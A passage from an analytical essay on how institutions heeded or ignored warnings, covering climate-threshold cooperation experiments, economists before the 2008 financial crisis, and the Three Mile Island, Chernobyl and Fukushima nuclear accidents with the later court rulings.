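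How much uncertainty is too much depends on the payoffs. In this game, a player who expects the others to do their part will buy the last expensive chip only if it is worth at least €1 to them. With a loss of €15, the possible thresholds can therefore span no more than about 15 chips, instead of 100. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg derived a dividing line of this kind and tested it in the lab. Behaviour changed sharply around it, as they had predicted. Better science could therefore greatly improve cooperation, but only if it reduced uncertainty enough to cross the line. A smaller reduction would have almost no effect.

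*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which groups cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, contributions suffered most when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups in that experiment did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and shared the burden equally. Communication also helped in another climate game, described in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, though it had no effect on the committed free riders.

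A crisis could get people to cooperate by convincing everyone that the loss will be larger than they had thought, as it did in the ten-country example. But with the threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, the loss would have to rise from €15 to €95 per player before a selfish person would buy an expensive chip. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives directly. A treaty could restrict trade with countries that don't join. If staying out costs countries more than they save by free-riding, each will want to join as long as it expects the others to join too, even if nobody knows where the threshold is.

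## Economists before the financial crisis of 2008

Before 2008, many leading economists thought that rich countries would no longer have severe economic crises. Then American house prices fell, and borrowers defaulted on mortgages that banks had bundled into securities and sold around the world. Lenders could not tell which banks would bear the losses, so they became afraid to lend to any. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, governments rescued many other firms, and the world economy went into its worst recession since the 1930s. The economists had published their reasons for feeling safe, so readers can check how much of their confidence the evidence supported.

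### Why economists felt safe

Ben Bernanke (2004), in *The Great Moderation*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described how much calmer the economy had become since the mid-1980s. The variability of quarterly growth had fallen by half, and that of inflation by about two thirds. Economists had three explanations. The structure of the economy might have changed, for example through better control of inventories and deeper financial markets. Central banks might have learned to set better policy. Or the economy might have been lucky, with fewer and smaller shocks. Bernanke pointed out that if the calm was mostly luck, there was no particular reason to expect it to last.

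The evidence for luck was fairly strong. James Stock and Mark Watson had simulated the American economy after 1984 under the monetary policy of the years before 1979. They found that inflation would have been clearly worse, but growth would have been about as steady as it was. Bernanke still gave better policy much of the credit. He pointed out that the Middle East was hardly calmer than in the 1970s and that financial crises had struck several regions in the 1990s, so it was hard to see how the economy had been lucky. This was a reasonable argument about ordinary recessions, but twenty calm years are little evidence of how likely an event is when it happens only once or twice a century.

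Robert Lucas, in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association in January 2003, went much further. He said that the "central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes". Most of the lecture was about whether smoothing out the remaining ups and downs would do much good. Lucas asked how much extra consumption would compensate a person for living with those ups and downs instead of a perfectly steady path with the same average. If λ is that extra share, σ is the typical deviation of consumption from its trend, and γ measures how much the person dislikes risk, then approximately

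λ = ½γσ²

American data for 1947–2001 gave σ = 0.032. With γ = 1, λ comes to about 0.0005, or a twentieth of 1 percent. Someone who spends $50,000 a year would pay about $25 a year to eliminate business cycles. Lucas also considered people who dislike risk more and people whom recessions hurt more, but he still thought it unrealistic to hope for a gain of more than a tenth of 1 percent.

Lucas's arithmetic is correct, but his data begin after the Great Depression. If one depression per century kept consumption 20 percent below normal for four years, then with the same γ, preventing it would be worth about 0.9 percent of consumption every year, more than fifteen times Lucas's figure. Lucas left this benefit out because he believed economists already knew how to prevent depressions, and his main evidence was half a century of American stability.

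When Time asked Lucas whether he had updated his views, he replied, "Why don't we wait until the recession/depression actually arrives?" He was right in a narrow sense, since American unemployment peaked at 10 percent after 2008, compared with about 25 percent in the 1930s. But governments and central banks had to improvise enormous rescues to keep it from going higher, so most people would not call preventing depressions a solved problem.

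The models also left out the part of the economy that failed. Lucas discussed at length a model by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith in which a shock to one family can affect other families only through wages and the return on capital, and no bank can collapse. A real bank might own assets worth 100 and owe 97, much of it repayable within days. If its assets lose 3 percent of their value, the bank owes as much as it owns. Lenders who fear this will demand their money back, the bank will have to sell assets quickly, and the falling prices will hurt every other bank that owns similar assets. Economists had good theories of bank runs by the 1980s, and Bernanke had become known for his research on the bank failures of the Depression. But the standard models that central banks used for policy mostly left out this work.

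In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed that the crunch was coming. The British Academy held a forum on her question, and Besley and Hennessy summarised the answers in a letter to her, *The Global Financial Crisis* (2009). They wrote that the models had been good at predicting small, short-term risks, but that few could predict what would happen when things went badly wrong. They added that many people had foreseen the crisis, though nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity.

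### Brooksley Born and derivatives

Brooksley Born gave an early warning as chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. She was worried about over-the-counter derivatives, private contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. In May 1998 the agency asked for public comment on whether its rules still suited this market (CFTC, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, 1998). According to *Lessons Learned?*, a case study of the dispute, the contracts had a notional value of $29 trillion. Notional value is the sum used to calculate payments and is usually far more than anyone can lose.

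Within hours, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns" about the request in *Joint Statement*. They headed the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and they questioned whether the CFTC had authority over these contracts. Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* repeats a report that Lawrence Summers of the Treasury had already telephoned Born to say that thirteen bankers in his office expected her plan to cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. If the report is accurate, Born's opponents were also warning of a crisis, but the crisis they predicted did not come. In July, Born (1998) objected in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* to a bill that would have stopped her agency from acting in this market, even in an emergency.

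Two months later, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the New York Federal Reserve persuaded a group of banks to put in $3.6 billion to save it. Congress had a good opportunity to reconsider Born's warning, but it temporarily barred the CFTC from making new rules for these contracts. According to a later U.S. Senate hearing, the chairmen of the two agriculture committees cited both the fund's near-collapse and the CFTC's plans when they asked a group of top regulators to study the market. The group's unanimous report led to a law, passed in December 2000 after Born had left office, that exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

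Born was right that the market was opaque and that regulators knew too little about it, but she did not predict a collapse in American housing. Interest-rate contracts, which made up most of the market, caused little trouble in 2008. The worst losses came from credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults and were still rare in 1998. The insurer AIG had sold them on mortgage securities without enough money to pay the claims. Regulation like the kind Born was considering might have limited the damage at AIG, but it would not have stopped lenders from giving mortgages to people who couldn't repay them.

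Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss* reports that Levitt now wishes regulators had done more. It also reports that Rubin has said he favoured closer scrutiny but thought it politically impossible. If Rubin remembers correctly, he wasn't complacent about derivatives, even though he signed a statement that helped to block the review.

### Raghuram Rajan at Jackson Hole

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave the warning that best described what went wrong. He spoke in August 2005 at a conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, honouring the retiring Federal Reserve chairman, Alan Greenspan. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, argued that changes in finance had given people reasons to take dangerous risks. In the 1950s and 1960s, he said, bankers had earned largely fixed salaries and feared losing their depositors. Modern investment managers gained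 a lot when they did well and lost much less when they did badly, and their pay also depended on how they performed against their rivals.

Such managers have an incentive to take tail risks, which are small chances of very large losses. One of Rajan's examples was a manager who guarantees other people's debts. Suppose a fund earns $2 million a year for guaranteeing a loan, with a 5 percent chance each year of having to pay out $60 million. On average, the fund loses $1 million a year. But the manager has a 77 percent chance of going five years without a payout and looking brilliant throughout. Rajan added that managers also copy each other, because a manager who makes the same mistake as the rest won't fall far behind them. If many of them take the same hidden risk, they can all get into trouble at once.

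Rajan also doubted that banks could rescue the markets as they had in 1998. Banks themselves now relied on liquid markets to offset the risks they had kept, so investors might distrust them just when everyone needed them to lend. He concluded that these developments might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor giving his own views, disagreed in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He argued that new financial products had spread risk more widely and made the system more resilient. His main evidence came from 2001–03, when share prices fell and defaults rose sharply but banks kept lending. He added that Japan, which had kept the bank-based system Rajan found safest, had had more trouble from its financial system than any other rich country. He also expected institutions to keep their managers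 from behaving recklessly, because the institutions had reputations to protect.

Kohn's evidence was real, but Rajan had already pointed out that a fall in share prices may do less harm than a shock to credit, so surviving one does not show that the system can survive the other. Kohn also took reassurance from the calm of 2001–03, much as participants in the near-miss experiments did from a storm that had left the house undamaged.

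At the conference, hosted by the Kansas City Fed, Summers called the premise of Rajan's paper "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided" (Kansas City Fed, 2005). Kohn unfairly accused Rajan of nostalgia for the old banks. In the full paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) says that he did not want to return to a system dominated by banks, and that financial change had on the whole made the world much better off.

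Rajan's forecast was modest, since he gave no date or numerical probability. He also focused on investment managers, including those at hedge funds, while the most damaging failures in 2008 were at banks, mortgage firms and AIG. But he got the mechanism mostly right. His proposals were also inexpensive. One was that top managers invest perhaps 10 percent of their pay in the funds they ran and leave it there until a year after they quit.

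### Warnings from central banks

Some central bankers were also worried. Besley and Hennessy told the Queen that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, had repeatedly said that markets seemed to be underestimating risk. The Bank of England's financial stability reports contained many similar warnings. In 2002 two BIS economists, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, had shown that unusually fast credit growth combined with high asset prices tended to come before banking crises, even when inflation was low. These warnings identified the right kind of danger, but not when a crisis would start or which firms would fail.

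### Why so many experts were wrong

If short data samples explain the complacency, economists who looked at more crises should have been more worried. Borio and Lowe fit this prediction, because they studied dozens of countries, many of which had gone through banking crises. But their work also shows that the data existed. American economists could have learned from Japan or Sweden, but most chose to treat their own country's postwar record as the relevant one. Their sample was short partly because they had already decided that other countries' crises did not apply to the United States.

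Besley and Hennessy mainly blamed a failure of "collective imagination", but they also blamed divided responsibility. One large British bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but they looked at individual loans and products. "Everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly," Besley and Hennessy wrote, while nobody had authority over the risk to the whole system. Divided responsibility describes Britain fairly well, since the Bank of England could publish warnings but had lost the power to supervise banks in 1998. It fits the United States less well. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in January 2011 that the crisis was avoidable and that the Federal Reserve, the only body that could have imposed prudent standards on all mortgage lenders, had failed to do so.

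The six Democratic appointees to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission endorsed its report, and the four Republican appointees dissented. Three of the dissenters pointed out that housing bubbles and bank failures had also occurred in European countries with different regulators. This is a good objection to explanations that depend on particular American officials, but not to the claim that those officials had powers they did not use.

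*With Us or Against Us* (2009), a blog post that reproduces part of a Wall Street Journal article, quotes Rajan's co-author Luigi Zingales as saying that people who come across dissent "put you in a box and label you and dismiss you". Rajan's own career did not suffer much, and he later became governor of India's central bank. But eminent dissenters are a poor test because they risk the least by speaking. The IMF's evaluation office provides better evidence. It interviewed IMF staff and reported in 2011 that several senior people thought strongly contrarian views could ruin a career. Such fear can explain why few people spoke up, but it can't explain people like Kohn and Lucas, who argued for the comfortable view in detail and seem to have believed it.

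Rajan's account of incentives implies that bankers took risks they knew to be bad because other people would bear the losses. There is some evidence for this. The law professor Lucian Bebchuk and his colleagues calculated that between 2000 and 2008, before the firms collapsed, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took home about $1.4 billion and those at Lehman about $1 billion. But Cheng, Raina and Xiong, in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), examined what people who worked with mortgage securities had done with their own homes. If these people had known that a crash was coming, they should have sold or at least avoided buying. They did no better than lawyers and stock analysts who had nothing to do with mortgages. Many bankers were therefore deceiving themselves as well as their customers. Bonuses may still have encouraged them not to look too closely at the risks, but this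 is harder to test.

Geoffrey Hodgson organised a rival letter to the Queen because, as he explains in *Letter to the Queen*, he found the British Academy's answer inadequate. He and his co-signatories blamed the profession for training economists with too much emphasis on mathematical technique and too little on history and institutions. This is a plausible explanation for the models that left out banks. But Rajan had a conventional training, and Borio and Lowe used ordinary statistics, so the profession's methods did not make the danger impossible to see.

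### What can be said for the economists

Crises are hard to time. Lucas argued in The Economist in 2009 that no model would ever forecast a sudden crash in asset prices, because investors who believed the forecast would sell at once and bring the crash forward. Because crises are rare, even an indicator that works much better than chance can give mostly false alarms. Suppose crises begin in 4 percent of years, and an indicator warns before 80 percent of them but also in 20 percent of other years. Over 1,000 years it would give 32 correct warnings and 192 false alarms, so one warning in seven would be correct.

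Some of the economists who seemed to have foreseen the 2008 crisis had also predicted crises that did not happen. In early 2005 Nouriel Roubini and Brad Setser warned that foreigners might soon stop financing America's trade deficit, which could cause a hard landing in 2005 or 2006. Foreigners kept lending, and when the crisis came in 2008 investors rushed into dollars. An official who had acted on every such warning would have done a lot of harm.

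The difficulty of predicting when a crisis will come is a good reason not to cause a recession to stop a boom, but a much weaker reason to reject cheap precautions. In the example above, the chance of a crisis rises from 4 to 14 percent after a warning, which would justify asking banks to keep more money in reserve. Born wanted public comments and Rajan wanted managers to share in their investors' losses, and neither request required knowing when the next crash would come. Bernanke could reasonably think in 2004 that the economy had become steadier, but Lucas had no good grounds for saying that the problem of depressions was solved.

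### What governments changed

After the crash, governments acted quickly. In April 2009 G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial regulation. In July 2010 President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which set up a council to watch for risks to the whole American financial system, required many derivatives to go through clearing houses, and gave the CFTC authority over much of the market that Born had asked about in 1998. In December 2010 an international committee of bank supervisors published the Basel III rules, which would require banks to fund at least 4.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets with common equity (shareholders' money), up from 2 percent. A further buffer of 2.5 percent brought the normal requirement to 7 percent. Other rules limited banks' total borrowing and required them to hold enough liquid assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals.

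Much of this relied on ideas and institutions that already existed, as Friedman and Kingdon would have expected. The Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker forum that rich countries created in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. Basel III also included an extra buffer for credit booms, and its guide for when to raise that buffer came from the work of Borio and Lowe. The new American consumer protection bureau grew out of a proposal that the law professor Elizabeth Warren published in 2007. Reforms of bankers' pay went less well. The European Union made banks defer part of their bonuses, but by the end of 2025 American regulators had repeatedly proposed the rules that Dodd-Frank required without adopting them.

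In *Financial and Economic Horizon-scanning*, Besley and Hennessy (2010) wrote to the Queen again about how her officials could look further ahead, so that she would never have to repeat her question.

Within ten years Congress began to loosen the rules. In 2018 it raised from $50 billion to $250 billion the assets at which American banks automatically face the stricter Dodd-Frank standards. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also weak supervision and the looser rules. That summer American regulators proposed raising capital requirements for large banks by about 16 percent. The banks lobbied hard against the plan, and the regulators never adopted that version.

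In November 2025, American regulators eased a borrowing limit on the largest banks, effective April 2026. They estimated that this would cut required capital by more than $200 billion at the banks' deposit-taking subsidiaries, but by less than 2 percent for the banking groups as a whole, so most of the money could not go to shareholders. Britain and the European Union have delayed parts of the final Basel rules until at least 2027. But the main Basel III requirements remain in force, and large banks have much more of their shareholders' money at risk than in 2007.

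## Three nuclear power accidents and the warnings before Fukushima

Nuclear power had three famous accidents between 1979 and 2011, and governments reacted very differently to each. All three involved roughly the same technology, which makes it easier to see what else shaped the response. Investigators and courts have also published much of what people in the industry knew beforehand.

After a reactor shuts down, radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying and producing heat, at first about 7 percent of the reactor's full power. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt within hours, as it did at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. The Chernobyl reactor exploded after its power rose out of control.

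### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault shut down a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A misleading indicator light made the operators think the valve had closed. They concluded that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the fuel melted.

Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed in time, and their reactor had been running at only 9 percent power. In February 1978 an engineer at the company that supplied both reactors wrote that operators needed new instructions, but the company did not send them before the Three Mile Island accident. The near miss at Davis-Besse alarmed too few people, as one would expect from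 the near-miss experiments.

The Option Space, a blog on AI governance, compares the responses to the three accidents. Three Mile Island released very little radioactivity and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Officials had contradicted each other, and a film about a nearly identical accident and its cover-up had opened twelve days earlier. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, and its report led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change its rules on operator training, emergency planning and control room design.

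The power companies also created their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. Each company could save money by neglecting safety, but an accident at any plant would hurt them all. INPO has reduced this collective action problem by setting standards, inspecting each plant, and letting the companies see how they compare with one another. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more even if nothing goes wrong.

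Other countries studied the accident but did not adopt a treaty in response. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and several countries changed their operator training. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-affiliated body, reviewed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending inspection teams to countries that invited them.

### Chernobyl

The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, had two dangerous features. At low power, steam bubbles in the cooling water sped up the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. The control rods, meant to stop the reaction, had graphite tips that could briefly speed it up as the rods went in. On 26 April 1986, operators running a safety test let the reactor fall into an unstable state, then pressed the emergency shutdown button. The power surged and the reactor exploded.

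Soviet designers had seen signs of both problems. A reactor of the same type near Leningrad had suffered a partial meltdown in 1975, and in 1983 tests at a plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the rods could raise the power. The designers proposed changes but had not made them by 1986, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous their shutdown button could be.

Fallout from Chernobyl drifted across Europe. Two days after the explosion, workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it to. According to The Option Space, Soviet officials did not give a full account until late August, at a meeting with the IAEA. By then the authorities had evacuated about 116,000 people.

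In September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions at the IAEA. One requires a country to notify the states that its radiation may reach, either directly or through the agency. The other sets out how countries can request and offer help in a nuclear emergency. The IAEA already had the Soviet Union and Western countries as members, as well as technical experts and lawyers who could draft treaties. It had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Few governments had paid much attention to them, but they gave the drafters texts to work from, and so were an example of what Friedman called ideas "lying around" when a crisis comes.

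Governments that signed the conventions also gave up little more than the freedom to keep an accident secret, though the Soviet Union had just shown that it valued that freedom. Even the promise to report accidents has proved hard to enforce. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced most probably to the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russia denied that an accident had happened there and notified nobody. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so Russia could argue that the convention did not apply.

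### Why only Chernobyl led to treaties

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami about 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where four of the six reactors stood 10 metres above the sea. The water flooded the emergency generators and switchboards, and three reactors melted down. Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only accidents rated 7, the highest level on the international severity scale. Yet the IAEA's member states responded to Fukushima only with a non-binding action plan.

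| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious contamination abroad | No | Yes | No |
| IAEA available to draft a text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gap in international law exposed | No | Yes, no duty to warn neighbours | Disputed |
| International result | Voluntary standards and inspections | Two conventions within five months | Non-binding action plan |

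The Option Space gives the IAEA much of the credit for how quickly the 1986 treaties were agreed, and it is hard to see who else could have brought both sides of the Cold War together so fast. But the agency existed during all three accidents, so although it may have been necessary for the treaties, it cannot explain why only one accident led to them.

Harm across borders explains more. Chernobyl contaminated farmland in countries that had no say in how the Soviet Union ran its reactors, while the wind carried most of Fukushima's fallout over the Pacific. The lack of a general treaty requiring countries to warn their neighbours is harder to separate from this harm. There was no such treaty at the time of Three Mile Island in 1979 either, but nobody had reason to notice because nothing dangerous had crossed a border.

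By 2011 the notification treaty existed, and so did a 1994 convention on nuclear safety, but the convention set no detailed standards for how a plant must withstand an accident. Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring new plants to be designed to avoid long-term contamination and existing plants to be upgraded towards the same goal. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. There was arguably a gap in the rules after Fukushima too, but closing it would have required owners to rebuild old plants, which costs far more than reporting an accident. Three accidents are too few to show how much each factor mattered, and the blog's list of five conditions for a treaty after a shock needs testing on other kinds of crisis.

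### The warnings before Fukushima

The first important warning came in July 2002 from a Japanese government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. Its seismologists examined tsunami earthquakes, which raise much larger waves than their shaking suggests. Three had struck along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan in about 400 years. None was known to have originated off Fukushima, but the seismologists concluded that another could occur anywhere along the trench.

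Three in 400 years is one every 133 years. If such earthquakes strike at random, the chance of at least one in thirty years is 1 − e^(−30/133), or about 20 percent. Each breaks roughly a quarter of the trench, so a particular stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, should have one about every 530 years. This gives a thirty-year chance of just under 6 percent. An engineer's whole career at the plant without such a wave would have been very weak evidence against the estimate.

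The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, was then preparing for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary applied the government's assessment to the site and estimated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. That June, staff took the result to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, and told him that a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. In July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further. The society was still working on it when the tsunami came.

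*News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, claims that TEPCO's executive committee had approved measures that employees had asked for, and that the executives then delayed and rejected them. Muto's defenders say that he was seeking expert advice on a disputed estimate before spending a lot of money. More study can be sensible when an estimate is uncertain, but TEPCO didn't waterproof the most important rooms while it waited for the result, though it could have.

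Another warning came from geologists, who had found sand that a tsunami left far inland in 869. In June 2009 the seismologist Yukinobu Okamura asked a government safety panel why TEPCO's review of the plant had ignored the earthquake that caused that tsunami. On 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster, TEPCO told the regulator about the 15.7-metre estimate, which its managers had seen almost three years earlier.

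Two other Japanese companies had acted without waiting for a disaster. The owner of the Tokai No. 2 plant raised the wall around its cooling pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres because of a new tsunami estimate from the local government. The 2011 wave reached about 5.4 metres there, and the plant kept enough power to cool its reactor. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, but its builders had considered past tsunamis and placed it almost 15 metres above the sea. It survived a wave of about 13 metres.

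### The safety myth

Japanese critics use the term "safety myth" for the belief that a serious accident could not happen in Japan. The government and the power companies had spent decades telling towns near the plants that the reactors were safe. After that, any expensive new safety measure looked like an admission that the plant had been dangerous all along. TEPCO acknowledged in October 2012 that it had feared such measures would worry the public, encourage lawsuits and lead to demands that it shut its reactors.

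Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which had powers independent of the government. The commission called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. The bureaucracy that regulated nuclear power also promoted it, and the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that officials put their organisations' interests ahead of public safety. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*, the commission described the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control.

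From 1990, the official safety guidelines allowed designers to disregard a long loss of all alternating-current power, on the assumption that the power lines or the emergency generators would soon be working again. But a tsunami can destroy both at once. If the regulator had required plans for a long blackout from any cause, TEPCO would have had to prepare for one even if it thought the wave was impossible.

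Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority, and suggested that other Japanese in the same positions might have done no better. This is the least convincing part of his account, because the owners of Tokai No. 2 and Onagawa were Japanese too, and American and Soviet companies and ministries had also failed to pass on warnings. The conclusion that beSpacific's *Report* reproduces is more useful because it attributes the accident to how the organisations and regulation worked rather than to individual incompetence.

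Kurokawa observed that Japan's nuclear industry had avoided learning the main lessons of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Its companies made some voluntary improvements in the 1990s, but these mostly dealt with faults that begin inside a plant. Two crises abroad were not enough to make the industry prepare for the accident it eventually had. Many American economists had likewise decided that they had little to learn from the banking crises in Japan and Sweden.

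### How strong the warnings were

TEPCO's defenders say the warnings look much clearer now than they did at the time. The headquarters that issued the 2002 assessment later rated its confidence in this part of it C, on a scale from A to D. A government disaster-planning council left the scenario out of its plans. Many seismologists doubted that the trench behaved the same way along its whole length, and the Fukushima stretch had no record of such an earthquake.

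The estimate also assumed a weaker earthquake than the one that occurred. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, points out that the assessment used a magnitude of 8.2, while the 2011 earthquake reached 9.1. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so the real earthquake released about 22 times as much energy. The estimated height of 15.7 metres was close to the actual wave's height of about 15 metres, partly by coincidence. In the calculation, the highest water came from the south. CNIC's *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees* explains that the state argued TEPCO would therefore have built a wall to the south of the plant, which would have been useless against the actual tsunami.

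These are good reasons to doubt that a seawall would have saved the plant, but weaker reasons for doing nothing. If a manager in 2008 had given the assessment only a one-in-ten chance of being right, he or she would have put the chance of such a wave within thirty years at about 0.6 percent. A Tokyo court later put the company's losses at 13.3 trillion yen, which makes the expected loss about 80 billion yen. That is comparable to the cost of the seawall and much more than the cost of watertight doors or a spare generator on a hill. The manager could not have known how large the losses would be, and the measures might have failed. But someone could have doubted the 15.7-metre estimate and still thought the cheaper precautions were worth buying.

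### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have disagreed about who was to blame, partly because they were answering different questions. In the only criminal trial, prosecutors had to prove that three former executives were guilty of professional negligence. The charges included the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, finding that they could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to the Daily Herald (2022). The judges doubted that the 2002 assessment was reliable enough, and they treated shutting down the plant as the step needed to prevent the accident. This set a high bar, because closing a power station may require a stronger warning than buying doors does. An appeal court upheld the acquittals in 2023 and the Supreme Court confirmed them in March 2025, by which time one defendant had died.

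In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, although three of the four earlier high court rulings had held it responsible. According to the official English version of *Judgments of the Supreme Court*, the majority could not find that an order to TEPCO would have prevented this accident or a similar one. They did not clearly decide whether officials should have foreseen the tsunami. One of the four judges, Mamoru Miura, dissented and argued that the regulator could also have required waterproofing.

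A month later, in a case brought by shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO the 13.3 trillion yen. The judges found that the executives could have prevented the disaster if they had taken the scientific data more seriously (Yamaguchi, 2022, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*). The shareholders had argued that the company could have put an emergency power source on higher ground (Taipei Times, 2025). In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court disagreed and reversed the decision, holding that the tsunami predictions had not been "pressing data" that required immediate action (MarketBeat, 2025, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*). The shareholders said they would appeal.

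Later rulings have followed the Supreme Court's decision that the state was not liable. In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more lawsuits by evacuees, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026). On 16 October 2026 the Sendai High Court also ruled that the state was not liable, and it rejected a demand by residents of the Tsushima district that the government and TEPCO clean up their land. The residents plan to appeal, according to *故郷きれいにして返せ/津島原発訴訟原告団が東京集会/岩渕・山添氏が連帯* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Akahata.

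Twelve days later a Tokyo court ordered TEPCO to pay 212 people a total of 63 million yen, about 300,000 yen each, but again found the state not liable. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reported the ruling in *일본 법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마 원전 피해 주민 212명에 5억 원 배상* and said that 22,625 people were still displaced in May 2026, down from about 160,000 in 2012.

These rulings do not show whether TEPCO ignored a good warning. TEPCO has repeatedly lost, but Japanese law makes the operator pay for nuclear damage whether or not it was negligent, as Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* notes of a ruling in September 2026. When the state won, the Supreme Court decided only that acting on the warning might not have helped.

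### Causes and public fear

The reforms after Three Mile Island mostly addressed what had gone wrong. The operators had misread their instruments and nobody had told them about Davis-Besse, so the reforms brought better training, clearer control rooms and a system for sharing experience. Public fear probably got these changes adopted faster than the tiny release of radiation would have on its own. Power companies had already begun cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, when costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected, so fear alone does not explain why American reactor construction ended.

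The two Chernobyl conventions dealt with the secrecy that followed the accident and would not have prevented the explosion. The technical repairs were more important. Soviet engineers changed the fuel and control rods in the remaining reactors of this type, several of which still run in Russia. The first international analysis, in 1986, relied on Soviet accounts and mainly blamed the operators. In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers revised it and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Had the engineers waited for that correction, the reactors would have stayed dangerous for six more years. In 1989 power companies from many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, modelled on INPO, so a reform that followed the American accident spread abroad only after a worse one.

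Germany closed its oldest reactors within days of the Fukushima accident and later passed a law to close the rest by 2022, though no German plant faced a tsunami like Japan's. Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only the previous autumn. Merkel argued that she had trusted the estimates of nuclear risk too much, since such an accident could happen in a country as technically advanced as Japan. It was reasonable to become more worried, but the accident was little evidence of the particular dangers of German reactors, and public opinion and approaching state elections did much to speed up the reversal.

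Japan's own reforms came closer to addressing the causes. In 2012 the country moved nuclear regulation from the ministry that promoted the industry to a new authority. The authority's 2013 rules require stronger protection against tsunamis and long power failures at old plants as well as new ones. The government has since become more supportive of nuclear power, and a 2023 law lets some reactors run for more than sixty years. But the regulator has kept some of its independence. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because there might be an active fault underneath. In June 2025 TEPCO gave up its plan to restart Unit 7 at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant before Unit 6, CNIC reports. The company will not finish Unit 7's compulsory backup safety facilities until August 2029, and without them it would have had to shut the reactor down again by October.

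## Pandemic preparedness from SARS to the Pandemic Agreement

Governments have had only three famous nuclear accidents to learn from, but disease outbreaks have alarmed them much more often. SARS spread from China in 2003, a new influenza from Mexico in 2009 and Ebola through West Africa in 2014, and Covid-19 followed in 2020. If crises make people prepare, governments should have been better prepared for each outbreak than for the one before.

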